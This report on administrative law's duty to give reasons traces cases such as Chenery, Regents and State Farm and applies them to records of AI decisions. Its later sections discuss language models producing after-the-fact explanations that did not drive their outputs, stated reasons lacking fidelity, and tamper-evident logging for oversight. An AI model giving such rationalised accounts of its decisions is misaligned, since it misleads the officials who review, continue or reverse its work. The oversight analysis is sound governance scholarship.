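# Administrative law's duty to give reasons as a model for records of AI decisions

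## Why public bodies must give reasons, and what a successor needs from them

The duty to give reasons legally requires a public body to state the grounds of its decision. It applies to a benefits office that stops someone's payments and to a regulator that writes a rule for a whole industry. A court can cancel a decision that the body has not explained. In the United States, the duty rests on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) and decades of court opinions. In the European Union, it rests on the treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Lawyers developed the duty for decisions that people make, and some now want to extend it to decisions that involve AI systems. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of every AI system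 they use in an official action.

People who design such records usually expect the reader to be a judge or an aggrieved citizen. A successor, a person or body that takes over a function and did not make the earlier decisions, would read them for other purposes. If people ever have to take work back from an AI system, they will be successors in this sense, and will need records that let them review the system's decisions, continue its work or undo it.

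### Agencies, delegation and judicial review

An administrative agency is a public body that runs or regulates one field under powers from a legislature. Caputo begins the modern American history in 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to deal with the railroads, because judges and legislators lacked the speed and technical knowledge to set rates. Later statutes follow the same pattern. In the Communications Act of 1934, at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Congress told the FCC to make communications services available to everyone "at reasonable charges" and left it to work out what that means in practice.

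Lawyers call this delegation. The US Constitution does not let Congress give away its legislative power, but the courts accept a grant of discretion if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The test is loose. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case comment in the Harvard Law Review, reports that the Supreme Court has struck down a statute for failing it only twice, both times in 1935. The Court has justified delegation by reasoning that in a complex and technical society "Congress simply cannot do its job absent an ability to delegate power", a passage quoted in a Cato Institute essay on the 2025 case.

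Delegation makes judicial review difficult. A court must examine whether a public body acted lawfully, yet its judges know far less than the agency about subjects such as emissions modelling or vehicle safety. While the U.S. Supreme Court was deliberating on *Chevron*, an air-pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," as quoted by Caputo. Since the Court's ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), American judges have decided questions of law for themselves. They defer on facts and policy, but under the APA they set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". In this arbitrary-and-capricious review, judges examine whether the agency reasoned its way to the decision, which they cannot do without its reasons.

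The logic is plainest in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975). Walter Bachowski lost a 1973 election for a district office of the United Steelworkers by 10,558 votes to 9,651. He complained to the Secretary of Labor, the only person Congress allowed to sue to overturn such an election. The Secretary had similar complaints about five other districts and sued over two of them, but he wrote to Bachowski that, based on the investigative findings, a suit was "not warranted". He gave no further explanation.

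Bachowski went to court. The justices reasoned that judges could not substitute their own judgment for the Secretary's, because Congress had relied on his special knowledge and discretion. Judges therefore needed a statement of his grounds and the essential facts behind them, to tell whether he had acted for a forbidden reason or for no reason at all. Except in rare cases, the Court added, judges should review only that statement, because a full trial of the facts would delay elections that Congress wanted settled quickly.

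American judges also have a constitutional motive for asking agencies for reasons instead of deciding the matter afresh. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, traces it to the 1930s, when the Supreme Court struck down New Deal laws as unreasonable and made that kind of judging suspect. Asking an agency to show its reasoning lets judges police rationality without appearing to make policy, and Mashaw finds EU judges doing much the same. However, Caputo observes that where courts do look at substance, they often ask whether a decision was plausible, not whether it was correct. A successor who inherits a decision that survived in court therefore knows little more than that somebody explained it passably.

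US judges review a decision on the administrative record, the material that was before the agency when it decided. Cane (2015), comparing American with English and Australian law, puts that record at the centre of American review of both rules and individual decisions. Judges look for contemporaneous reasons, which the agency gave when it acted, and distrust post hoc rationalisations, which it first offers afterwards, usually in its own defence. *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) is the classic source of that rule, and *State Farm* (1983), a case on car safety, is the leading one on how full an explanation must be. When the reasons fall short, a court may send the decision back to the agency (remand), cancel it (vacatur), or do both.

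### What the duty is for

Judges and scholars usually defend the duty to give reasons by arguing that it improves decisions, gives the people affected a fair chance to challenge them, and lets courts and legislatures keep control of officials.

Having to give reasons may improve the decision itself. The Court in *Bachowski* said that a reasons requirement "promotes thought" and makes an official cover the relevant points. It also noted the appeals court's view that this would matter even if no judge could review the decision. *PAN v Minister of National Security* (2024) was heard by the Privy Council, the London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, Lady Simler held in that case that reasons "concentrate the mind". This claim about human psychology is plausible, but judges tend to assert it without measuring it.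 *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which having to explain a decision affected people's choices both for better and for worse.

The cases give firmer support to the idea that reasons give people a fair chance to challenge a decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), on ending welfare payments, the US Supreme Court required the deciding official to state reasons and point to the evidence. On Mashaw's reading, this keeps the hearing from being a charade. In *Heylens* (1987), the European Court of Justice held that a worker whom a national authority turns down must be able to judge, with full knowledge of the relevant facts, whether going to court is worthwhile.

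Reasons also help people outside the courts hold public bodies to account. Mashaw notes that legislators who cannot monitor every office may leave the monitoring to citizens, and citizens who are given reasons can spot errors. Krent (2022) sets out an argument by the legal scholar Eidelson that judges who refuse late or contrived explanations force an administration to acknowledge its real reasons and face the political consequences. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), where it linked reasons given at the time of a decision to accountability and to public confidence that the government had not invented them for litigation.

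Mashaw thinks all of this misses something. He argues that exercising power over people without giving reasons treats them as objects rather than as citizens who can reason for themselves. Kochan (2026) takes up this passage in an article that draws on the Declaration of Independence.

None of these accounts discusses giving reasons for the benefit of the next official. Mashaw lists the people to whom an administrator might owe an explanation: superiors, elected politicians, judges, officials of equal rank, the general public, and the particular person or firm concerned, but not the administrator's successors. Guidance from Maddocks, an Australian law firm, comes closest, listing among the benefits of reasons the background they give to those who must implement a decision.

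American law provides for successors in its record-keeping rules, which are separate from the duty to give reasons. A section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *What records are required to provide for adequate documentation of agency business?*, requires agencies to create records that help officials "and their successors in office" to act. The Code defines adequate documentation largely by what would protect the legal and financial rights of the government and of the people affected. The duty to give reasons helps successors only as a by-product, because the agency writes its reasons for a court or a complainant, and the next official gets only what those readers needed.

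### Reviewing, continuing and reversing a decision

The Bachowski file is a fair test of how much a successor needs from the stated reasons. Suppose that in 1980 a new official takes over responsibility for union elections at the Department of Labor, and everyone who handled the 1973 complaints has left.

A successor may want to review whether the District 20 decision was sound given what the department knew then. She needs the complaint, the investigators' findings, the test the Secretary applied and his actual reason for the decision. His letter to Bachowski contains none of these. The fuller statement he later wrote under court order helps, because it includes his finding that the irregularities had not affected the election. If the file also shows how many votes each irregularity could have affected, she can compare the total with the 907-vote margin and decide whether she agrees.

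To continue the work, the successor must decide the next complaint as the department would have, unless she has cause to differ. For that she needs a ground wider than the one case. Reasons often supply it. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) quotes Frederick Schauer's point that giving a reason typically means stating a rule or principle broader than the decision. She also needs to know where the rule stops. Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, and why similar-looking cases came out differently. A list of the main factors is a great help in reviewing a decision. To decide new cases, she must also know what would have changed the old outcome, and why the Secretary sued over two other districts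 and not this one.

A successor needs the most from the file when she wants to reverse a policy. Suppose she thinks the department has demanded too much proof that a violation affected the result, and wants to sue more readily. She has to find out what the strict test was for, which alternatives her predecessors weighed, and what problems the test prevented, such as lawsuits that would leave a union's leadership in doubt for years. She also has to know about reliance interests, meaning what people have built or committed because they trusted the existing decision to stand. Unions, for example, may have designed their election procedures around the old test. A statement that justifies one refusal to sue need not mention any of this. A good record would also show her which decisions can still be changed, since some probably can't. Congress gave the Secretary sixty days from a complaint to bring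 a suit, so by 1980 she could change the policy for later elections but could hardly change the result in District 20.

### When the decision-maker is an AI system

In this report, an AI system is an AI decision-maker if its output takes effect as a decision, or if a person adopts the output without adding reasoning of their own. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the federal inventory for 2025, 445 of them high-impact, according to Caputo. The inventory counts uses rather than decisions, so it does not show how many of these systems are AI decision-makers.

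When an AI system is involved in a decision, a successor will find the file harder to understand. A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces an output. Any grounds for the output lie in those numbers. Researchers can interpret some of them, but nobody can currently read them in full, and Caputo treats verifying a model's reasoning directly in this way as a speculative prospect.

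Officials' minds can't be inspected either. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite psychological research from 1977 on how inaccurately people explain their decisions afterwards. But a court can question officials, and they have colleagues who know the files. In *Overton Park* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had given no reasons at the time for the route of a highway, and the Supreme Court let the trial judge call him and his officials to testify. A successor to an AI system may have no such people to ask. Caputo describes a federal government that is cutting its expert staff while under orders to adopt AI faster. The cuts may not fall on the offices that adopt AI, but where they do, the people who could have reconstructed an old decision are no longer there to ask.

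Scholars disagree about whether the duty can carry over to AI. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued in 2017 that AI systems could generally give the kind of explanation that the law asks of people, sometimes at considerable cost, and should meet a similar standard. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues answer that reason-giving in law works mainly by making human decision-makers take more care, because they know they will have to explain their decisions. They argue that this effect is lost when no human decides, but reasons still make the decision look authoritative, which invites manipulation.

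This is a good argument against relying on explanations for the person affected, but it is partly out of date. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a demand for reasons can change the output, for better or worse. The argument also doesn't address the successor, who needs reasons that are true and usable, whether or not having to give them made the decision-maker more careful. Helping successors was a by-product of giving reasons in human administration, but it may turn out to be the best argument for demanding reasons from an AI system.

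An AI system's usefulness to a successor through its records depends on four conditions, each of which can fail separately. The system, or the people who run it, must have recorded reasons when it decided. The record must have fidelity, meaning that those reasons actually produced the decision. A human official fails this condition through pretext, a stated reason that is not the real one, but a model may fail it with nothing resembling an intention to mislead. The reasons must also be adequate, meaning that they say enough for a reader to work with. Finally, someone must make the operator keep them.

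An archive of every activation would be complete but, for now, nearly useless to the official in the example. A fluent paragraph beside each decision could be easy for her to use and still be wrong about what drove the output. Enforcement is also a problem, because the Secretary explained himself only because a losing candidate sued him, and an official who arrives seven years later has no such lawsuit to bring.

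## The rule against reasons supplied afterwards

A successor can rely on the reasons for an old decision only if somebody recorded them at the time. American courts hold agencies to a similar standard, and reject a post hoc rationalisation even when it is better than the original reason. The *Chenery* dispute, over shares in a utility company, reached the Supreme Court twice. The company's managers won the first time and lost the second, because the agency had issued the same order on the same facts but given new reasons for it.

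### The managers' shares

The U.S. Supreme Court case *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) concerned the reorganisation of Federal Water Service Corporation, a holding company that owned shares in water, gas and electricity companies. Under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, Federal could reorganise only with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. Starting in 1937, Federal's managers, including C. T. Chenery, proposed three plans that would have given part of the new company to the class of stock through which they controlled the old one. The SEC objected, and the managers withdrew all three.

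Their fourth plan, of March 1940, cancelled that class and gave most of the new company to the holders of preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of common stock for dividends. While the Commission was considering the plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares through brokers on the open market, enough to give them more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. They openly admitted that they wanted to protect their interests in the company.

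In September 1941 the Commission approved the plan with one change. Other preferred shareholders would receive stock in the new company, but the managers had to surrender their shares for the price they had paid plus 4 per cent interest. The Commission accepted that the managers had bought honestly, disclosed everything and paid a fair price. It objected on the legal ground that managers who draw up a reorganisation owe the shareholders a "duty of fair dealing", much as trustees do, and so may not buy the company's stock in the meantime. It said it was only applying principles that the courts had already established.

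The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principle. The cases the Commission cited concerned formal trustees, or people who had schemed to defraud creditors, and the law did not stop directors from buying their own company's stock. The Commission's lawyers now made a stronger argument to the Court, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and hold legal powers that no other shareholder has, and that the Commission knew this from long experience. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, agreed that the Act allowed the Commission to act on such considerations. But the Commission had not based its decision on them, and he held that judges must measure its action by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

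An appeal court normally upholds a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. Frankfurter explained why agencies are different. Whether managers may buy stock during a reorganisation is a question of policy, which Congress had left to the Commission. The judges sent the case back because upholding the order on the lawyers' argument would have meant making a policy choice for commissioners who had never made it.

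Frankfurter knew that the Commission might find a sounder basis. In a letter to Chief Justice Harlan Stone nine days before the ruling, Frankfurter (1943) agreed that a general rule from the Commission would have created "a totally different situation". He had preferred to suggest this "by innuendo rather than explicitly", so that the Commission would not take it as a hint to issue such a rule.

### The same order on a new ground

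The Commission then reconsidered the case and reaffirmed its order in February 1945 without hearing new evidence, as the appeals court recorded in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1946). This time the Commission relied on the 1935 Act and its own experience of reorganisations. Managers file the plan, can amend it at any time, and may learn early what the Commission thinks of it. They also control the accounts and dividends that affect the share price. If they are buying stock at the same time, they have a motive to encourage other shareholders to sell cheaply. The Commission still accepted that Federal's managers had acted in good faith, but thought this made no difference because nobody could realistically prove that such purchases had done no harm.

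The managers argued that their first victory had settled the matter. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court answered that it had held "no more and no less" than that the first order could not stand on the reasons the Commission had supplied. The Commission's mistake gave the managers no right to their profit. The Commission had reconsidered the problem, as it was obliged to, and this time the justices upheld its order.

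The rule therefore governs only the ground of a decision. An agency that loses under *Chenery* may reach the same outcome again, provided that it makes a new decision and states the ground on which it now relies. The Commission's ground in 1945 was much the same in substance as its lawyers' argument in 1943, but this time the commissioners, to whom Congress had given the choice, had made it themselves and put their names to it.

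The managers lost their shares on either ground, but the difference would matter to an official deciding a later case. Suppose a director of another company buys a few shares during a reorganisation, for unrelated reasons. On the 1941 ground he has broken his duty, because the Commission applied it to any purchase by the people in control, however fair. In 1945 the Commission noted that special treatment might be inappropriate for incidental purchases like his. An official who inherited the order with only the 1941 ground would probably take his shares, while one who also had the 1945 ground might well let him keep them.

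### Elaborating an old reason and adding a new one

The U.S. Supreme Court made a finer distinction in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a 2012 programme that let unauthorised immigrants who had arrived as children apply for a renewable two-year protection from removal. Recipients could also work legally and qualify for some federal benefits. About 700,000 people had used the programme by the time the government tried to end it.

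In September 2017 the Attorney General advised the Department of Homeland Security that DACA was unlawful because it shared the legal defects that courts had found in a related programme for parents. The next day the Acting Secretary, Elaine Duke, issued the first memorandum. She summarised the litigation and the Attorney General's letter, wrote that she had considered them, and concluded, without giving any other reason, that the department should terminate DACA.

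A federal court in Washington found this explanation too thin, and in April 2018 it gave the department 90 days to provide a fuller one. By then Kirstjen Nielsen had replaced Duke, so she had to explain a decision she had not made. In the second memorandum, Nielsen declined to disturb Duke's decision and set out her "understanding" of it. She gave three reasons and described each as sufficient on its own: DACA was unlawful; even if it was lawful, the department had serious doubts about its legality and wanted to avoid legally questionable policies; and she had policy objections, among them that relief for a whole class of immigrants should come from Congress.

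Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, explained that an agency in this position has two options. It can elaborate on its original reasons without adding new ones, or it can make a new decision, which is not limited to those reasons but must follow the procedures that a new decision requires. Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons.

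The majority then checked Nielsen's reasons against Duke's memorandum. Duke had relied on illegality, so the first reason was not new. Roberts thought the second, doubt about the programme's legality, was meaningfully different, because an agency that is unsure whether a programme is lawful might choose to do nothing, whereas one that finds it unlawful presumably has to act. Nielsen's policy objections appeared nowhere in the memorandum. The majority therefore considered only illegality. It set Duke's decision aside because she had not considered keeping the protection from removal without the benefits, and had ignored people's reliance interests.

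Roberts defended the rule partly on grounds of accountability and public confidence. He also argued that if an agency can change its reasons during a lawsuit, the challengers and the judges must "chase a moving target". Nielsen wrote nine months after Duke, when three courts had already found flaws in the original explanation. Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied that the rule was aimed at lawyers' arguments, and that Nielsen was the responsible official. Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker".

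### Exceptions and objections

The rule has exceptions. The APA requires judges to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", so an error that made no difference to the decision does not undo it. Judges may also decline to send a case back when the result is certain. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969), four justices voted to enforce a labour board's order, although they thought the board had made the underlying rule improperly, because sending the case back would have been "an idle and useless formality".

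Frankfurter's reasoning in 1943 suggests where these exceptions should end. He applied the rule to orders that depend on a policy choice or judgement that only the agency can make. If the law leaves the agency just one course, a remand achieves nothing. The government argued in *Regents* that a new decision would be a useless formality there too. Roberts replied that procedural requirements often look that way, but that this one served important purposes. The department also still had choices, such as whether to keep part of the programme, so nobody could be sure that it would decide the same way again.

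Critics have complained since 1943 that the rule wastes effort. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court ruling of that year, thought the Commission's reasons perfectly clear and could not see how "more words or different words" would improve them. He had a point, because the case ended more than five years after the original order, with the same order on the same evidence. In 2020, Kavanaugh similarly saw little sense in refusing to consider a Cabinet Secretary's explanation because it came late, and then sending the case back so that her department could explain itself again. Justice Samuel Alito complained that judges had stopped the government from ending DACA for an entire presidential term without ever holding that it lacked the power to do so. The Regulatory Review's *A Dream Deferred* reads the 2020 ruling as leaving the government "a wide opening" to try again.

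Justice Robert Jackson dissented from the second *Chenery* ruling, joined by Frankfurter, who had written the first opinion. Jackson thought that if an agency could save an order by rewriting its reasons, judicial review became "a hopeless formality" for the people affected. He also mocked the Court for deferring to the Commission's accumulated experience of a problem that, by the Court's own account, the Commission had never faced before. If he was right, the reasons the Commission gave in 1945 were themselves partly a rationalisation. The rule makes an agency date its reasons and take responsibility for them, but it can't ensure that they are sincere.

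Pierce, in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026), supports strong review but thinks that justices who stick closely to statutory text could weaken the wider duty, because the APA expressly requires little explanation. They could return to the standard of a 1935 case in which the Court upheld an agency's action because the agency's lawyer argued that there might have been a plausible justification for it. That standard would allow the kind of reason that *Chenery* excludes. However, the Court decided *Chenery* after that case and three years before Congress passed the APA, so the history is mixed. Pierce also notes that the justices still enforce the duty, and did so unanimously in 2025.

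### When a model explains itself later

Suppose an agency's AI system refuses a licence in January, and in September a new official asks it why. If the system runs on a large language model, it keeps nothing from the January run except any text somebody saved. It generates a new answer from the official's question and any papers she attaches, and that answer may have little to do with what produced the refusal.

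By the time the official asks the model to explain the refusal, the supplier may have updated or replaced the model, the agency may have rewritten its standing instructions, and the software may fetch different documents. Her question also includes the outcome, so the model only has to produce grounds that fit a refusal, and her wording may suggest some. Many systems also choose their words partly at random, so she could ask twice and get two different explanations. Even with the same model and papers, the explanation would come from a separate run. Running the old model again can help test its recorded reasons, but it can't replace a record.

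The agency might reply that the explanation deserves weight because it comes from the same system that made the decision. Kavanaugh made a similar point about Nielsen's memorandum, and the majority's answer applies with more force here, because Nielsen was an accountable official with the power to decide again and a model answering a question is not. If an official approved the refusal without any reasoning of her own and later writes a justification for it, that justification is also post hoc.

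An agency could use a model to elaborate on an old reason, but only if it recorded that reason when it made the decision. The majority in *Regents* could separate Nielsen's old reasons from her new ones because it could compare them with Duke's memorandum. If the January record contains only the word "refused", a later reader can't tell a fuller version of the original reason from an invented one.

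### What the agency must fix at the moment of decision

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) applies the timing rule from *Regents* to records of decisions by people and by automated systems. Brandes, an independent researcher, argues that the deciding authority should make the record when it issues the decision, because a reader cannot tell a later record from a rationalisation. His proposed format gives the times of the record and the decision, and an automated check compares them. He has tried the format only on invented records and accepts that a false record can pass every check.

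For the rule to have any force against an AI decision-maker, the agency has to record four things when the system decides. One is the text of the reasons, including any intermediate reasoning, word for word and in the order the model produced it. The order matters because a language model writes its output from beginning to end, so a paragraph that follows the verdict cannot have influenced it. A court would probably accept such a paragraph as contemporaneous if the agency issued it with the decision, but there is reason for a successor rule for AI decisions to be stricter.

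The agency must also save the application, the standing instructions and every document that the software fetched. A link to a database is not enough, because the entries may change. A successor needs these inputs to check whether the model received the facts in the stated reasons, and to tell a mistake by the model from a mistake in the file.

The record should identify the exact version of the model and its settings, since a supplier can change the model behind a product name. If the supplier later withdraws that version, the successor can no longer run it, but she can still see which other decisions came from it and so which ones to reopen if she finds a fault.

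Finally, somebody outside the agency should hold the time stamp, because an agency that controls its own logs can backdate them. The agency can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters a single character. It can deposit the fingerprint with an auditor or a public archive when the decision goes out, without handing over the file. If the file still matches the fingerprint later, the text existed by that date and nobody has edited it since.

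The deposit has to be tied to one case, or the agency could deposit several sets of reasons for the same refusal and later produce whichever suited it. Omissions are harder to catch. Brandes relies on earlier work on AI agents showing that a record written only by the audited party cannot prove that nothing is missing. An outside holder could spot a missing record only if it also knew how many decisions the agency had issued, for example from the letters sent to applicants.

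A successor who has all this should treat any later explanation as commentary. It may still help her, for instance by exposing a weakness in the recorded reasons or suggesting a better ground for the same result. She should keep it beside the original record, marked with its date, the version that produced it and the question that prompted it. If the better ground persuades her, she can make a new decision on that ground in her own name, as the Commission did in 1945.

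The successor can do this without the problems that Black and Kavanaugh complained of, which arise because judges enforce the rule by cancelling decisions and sending them back. She can leave the January refusal in force while keeping the two sets of reasons apart.

If the agency recorded no reasons in January, the file should show that. The new official can then decide whether the refusal matters enough to reconsider. If a colleague has filled the gap with an undated generated paragraph, the official may mistake it for the original reason and apply it to the next applicant.

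## What an adequate explanation must contain

An agency can record its reasons on the day it decides, keep them word for word, and still leave out the most important point. American judges check for this omission in arbitrary-and-capricious review, and their standard description of it comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a dispute about seat belts.

### The missing airbags

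In the Supreme Court case *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), insurers challenged a decision by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets car safety standards. Its standard had required seat belts since 1967, but too few people wore them, so the agency turned to passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. The two kinds were airbags and automatic belts, which stay attached to the door and fit themselves around the occupant. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. The Secretary of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in one kind or the other in all new cars by model year 1984.

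In 1981, under a new administration, NHTSA cancelled the requirement before it took effect. It had assumed in 1977 that carmakers would put airbags in 60 per cent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, and people could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off permanently. Once detached, an automatic belt worked like an ordinary one, protecting people only if they chose to fasten it. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even 5 percentage points. It considered costs of about $1 billion unreasonable for such a doubtful benefit, and feared that an expensive failure would turn the public against safety rules.

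This explanation seems clear and sensible, yet all nine justices found it inadequate. If detachable belts didn't work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. Justice Byron White wrote for the Court that "not one sentence" of the agency's statement discussed that option. The industry's lawyers offered reasons against it, such as that airbags were difficult to fit in small cars. The agency had not given those reasons itself, so under *Chenery* the justices ignored them. White did not require agencies to consider every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to consider airbags because they were one of the two devices that the cancelled rule already allowed.

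In 1978, NHTSA had also approved an automatic belt that occupants could loosen to get out but could not detach. In 1981 it rejected this belt, grouping it with the ignition interlock, an unpopular device that stopped a car from starting until people fastened their belts. It did not explain why the public would dislike the two equally, and all nine justices agreed that it should have explained this too.

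The justices split five to four over detachable belts. In NHTSA's surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits, 84 per cent of drivers used automatic belts, against 34 per cent for manual belts. The agency discounted the surveys because the cars had interlocks and their buyers were untypical, although the 1980 Chevette had no interlock and its figures were still 70 and 31 per cent. The majority accepted that this was a judgement for the agency, but objected that NHTSA had overlooked a difference between the two types of belt. Once reattached, an automatic belt works on every later trip, while a manual belt must be fastened each time. Between 20 and 50 per cent of motorists wore belts occasionally, and with automatic belts their forgetfulness might leave them belted.

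Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four, thought the agency's explanation on this point was "by no means a model" but adequate, because NHTSA had accepted that belt use would probably rise a little and had judged that the gain was not worth the cost. The justices split over this thin explanation, though they had agreed easily on the point where the agency had written nothing.

After the case went back, the Secretary adopted a new standard that required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in beginning in September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief. The Secretary thus changed the rule on reconsideration, whereas in *Chenery* the agency had reached the same result with better reasons.

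### Four questions for any decision

White listed four defects that would normally make a rule arbitrary. Each one gives a reader a question to ask of any decision, including one that no court will ever see:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Which considerations carried weight, and does the law allow each of them?
- The agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. What is missing, starting with the options that were already on the table?
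- The agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence it had. Does the file support each statement of fact in the reasons?
- The explanation is too implausible to reflect a difference of view or the agency's expertise. Could an informed person who disagrees still see how someone might have decided this way?

All four rest on a requirement that White took from an earlier case, a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The reader must be able to see how the facts led to the choice. Judges will uphold an unclearly written decision if they can reasonably make out how the agency reached it.

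A successor will have most trouble with omissions. She can check a statement of fact against the file, but the text may not show her that an option is missing. In State Farm, the old rule named airbags and the insurers had complained, so the justices noticed that the agency had not considered requiring them. A successor may have neither advantage, so the decision-maker needs to list the serious alternatives and give at least a sentence on why it rejected each.

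### How strictly judges apply the test

Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court decided a case that points the other way, *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the boards that license power stations to assume that certain long-lived wastes would never leak once buried, which nobody could verify. The Commission acknowledged that water might get in after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion, but said it had offset any optimism by assuming, in the same table of estimates, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. The Court upheld the no-leak assumption without dissent, saying that a court reviewing predictions "at the frontiers of science" must generally be "at its most deferential". It did not explain how this differs from ordinary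 deference.

Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, argue that *Baltimore Gas* describes the law better than *State Farm* does. They counted 64 arbitrariness challenges that the Supreme Court had decided on the merits since the term of those two cases, and agencies had lost five on that ground alone. In their view an agency need only act on reasons, and these may be second-order reasons, that is, reasons for deciding without a full answer to the underlying question. An agency short of time or information may have good reason to choose a policy without comparing it with every feasible alternative. They add that experts often know things they cannot easily explain to a judge.

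The count doesn't prove that judges are lenient, because agencies would also win often if judges were strict and agencies wrote careful explanations in response. Gersen and Vermeule concede this, and note that the government might take only its stronger cases to the Supreme Court. The studies they cite put agencies' success rate in the courts of appeals at roughly 64 to 80 per cent, depending on the agency and the method. An agency that expects review in those courts runs enough risk of losing that it can't treat its explanation as a formality.

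The two 1983 rulings also conflict less than their reputations suggest. The Commission had explained why it discounted the risk of leaks, while NHTSA had written nothing about requiring airbags. The judges deferred only on the point that the agency had addressed. Gersen and Vermeule say that the *State Farm* opinion is narrower than the strict doctrine lawyers have built on it.

The point about expertise is harder for a successor to accept than for a judge. A judge who trusts the experts' unspoken knowledge can assume that they still run the programme, but a successor arrives after they have left and has no access to whatever they could not put into words.

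Legal opinion is still changing. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have decided for themselves what statutes mean. In *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, Bolinder (2026) argues that they should do this first, and only then review the agency's choice within those limits, with great deference, asking whether it was reasonable and reasonably explained. He finds the same two steps in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), in which the justices told lower courts to defer substantially to an agency's environmental review of a railway. Bolinder warns that if judges merge the steps, they will end up deferring to agencies on the law again. It seems to follow that an agency can expect little deference on whether it considered a forbidden factor, since what Congress allowed it to consider depends on what the statute means.

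If the justices took the textualist course that Pierce fears, an agency might have to give little more than the APA's "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Pierce argues on pragmatic grounds that, because Congress can no longer legislate across party lines, a strong duty is needed to keep each new President from making sweeping changes without reasons or evidence. He would extend the duty to the President, whom the APA does not cover. For now the Court is closer to his position. It described reasoned decision-making as important in *Loper Bright* and unanimously enforced the duty in *FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments* (2025).

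Judges review an agency's reasons with restraint partly because they should not make policy in its place. That concern doesn't apply to a successor, who has taken over the agency's job, so she can ask the four questions as strictly as she likes.

### Asking a model the same questions

*Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, applies arbitrariness review to hypothetical cases in which agencies rely on machine-learning models. In one, the SEC's model flags firms that lend securities for short periods, and the staff confirm the pattern in their own enforcement records. This raises no new problem, because the agency can state and defend its reason without mentioning the model.

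In another example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trains a model on reports of side effects. The model predicts that drugs combining three features, including a certain chemical structure, will seriously harm children. Nobody knows why the combination would be dangerous, and the agency can't support the finding with past data, but the model has done well in tests. The FDA orders extra testing for all such drugs. The four questions are much harder to answer in this case.

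Forbidden factors can enter a model even when its designers try to keep them out. *Machine Rulemaking* describes a hiring tool that Amazon trained mostly on men's CVs, and which marked down any CV containing the word "women's". The engineers tried to neutralise the bias, but dropped the project after four years because they could not rule out that the model would discriminate in another way. A model can also nearly ignore a factor that the law requires. If a statute lists three factors, an agency can prove that it fed the model data on all three, even though the model gives 99.99 per cent of the weight to two of them.

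Sometimes nobody asks the model the important question. Coglianese's *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, looked for savings in veterans' health care by asking a large language model which contracts were not "directly supporting patient care". They treated those contracts as candidates for cancellation. The model relied on the contracts' wording and did not weigh the reasons for buying each service from outside. It apparently picked out contracts for critical safety equipment. The staff repeated NHTSA's mistake with airbags, because nobody considered the alternative of keeping a contract for some reason other than direct care.

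When a language model has written out its reasons, the easiest thing to check is whether the evidence supports a statement. Coglianese reports that Google's Gemini named the winners of two college football games before either had started. It was right about one and wrong about the other. A reader who saw only the answers could not have known which was right, but one who had the sources and the date would have seen that neither answer had any support.

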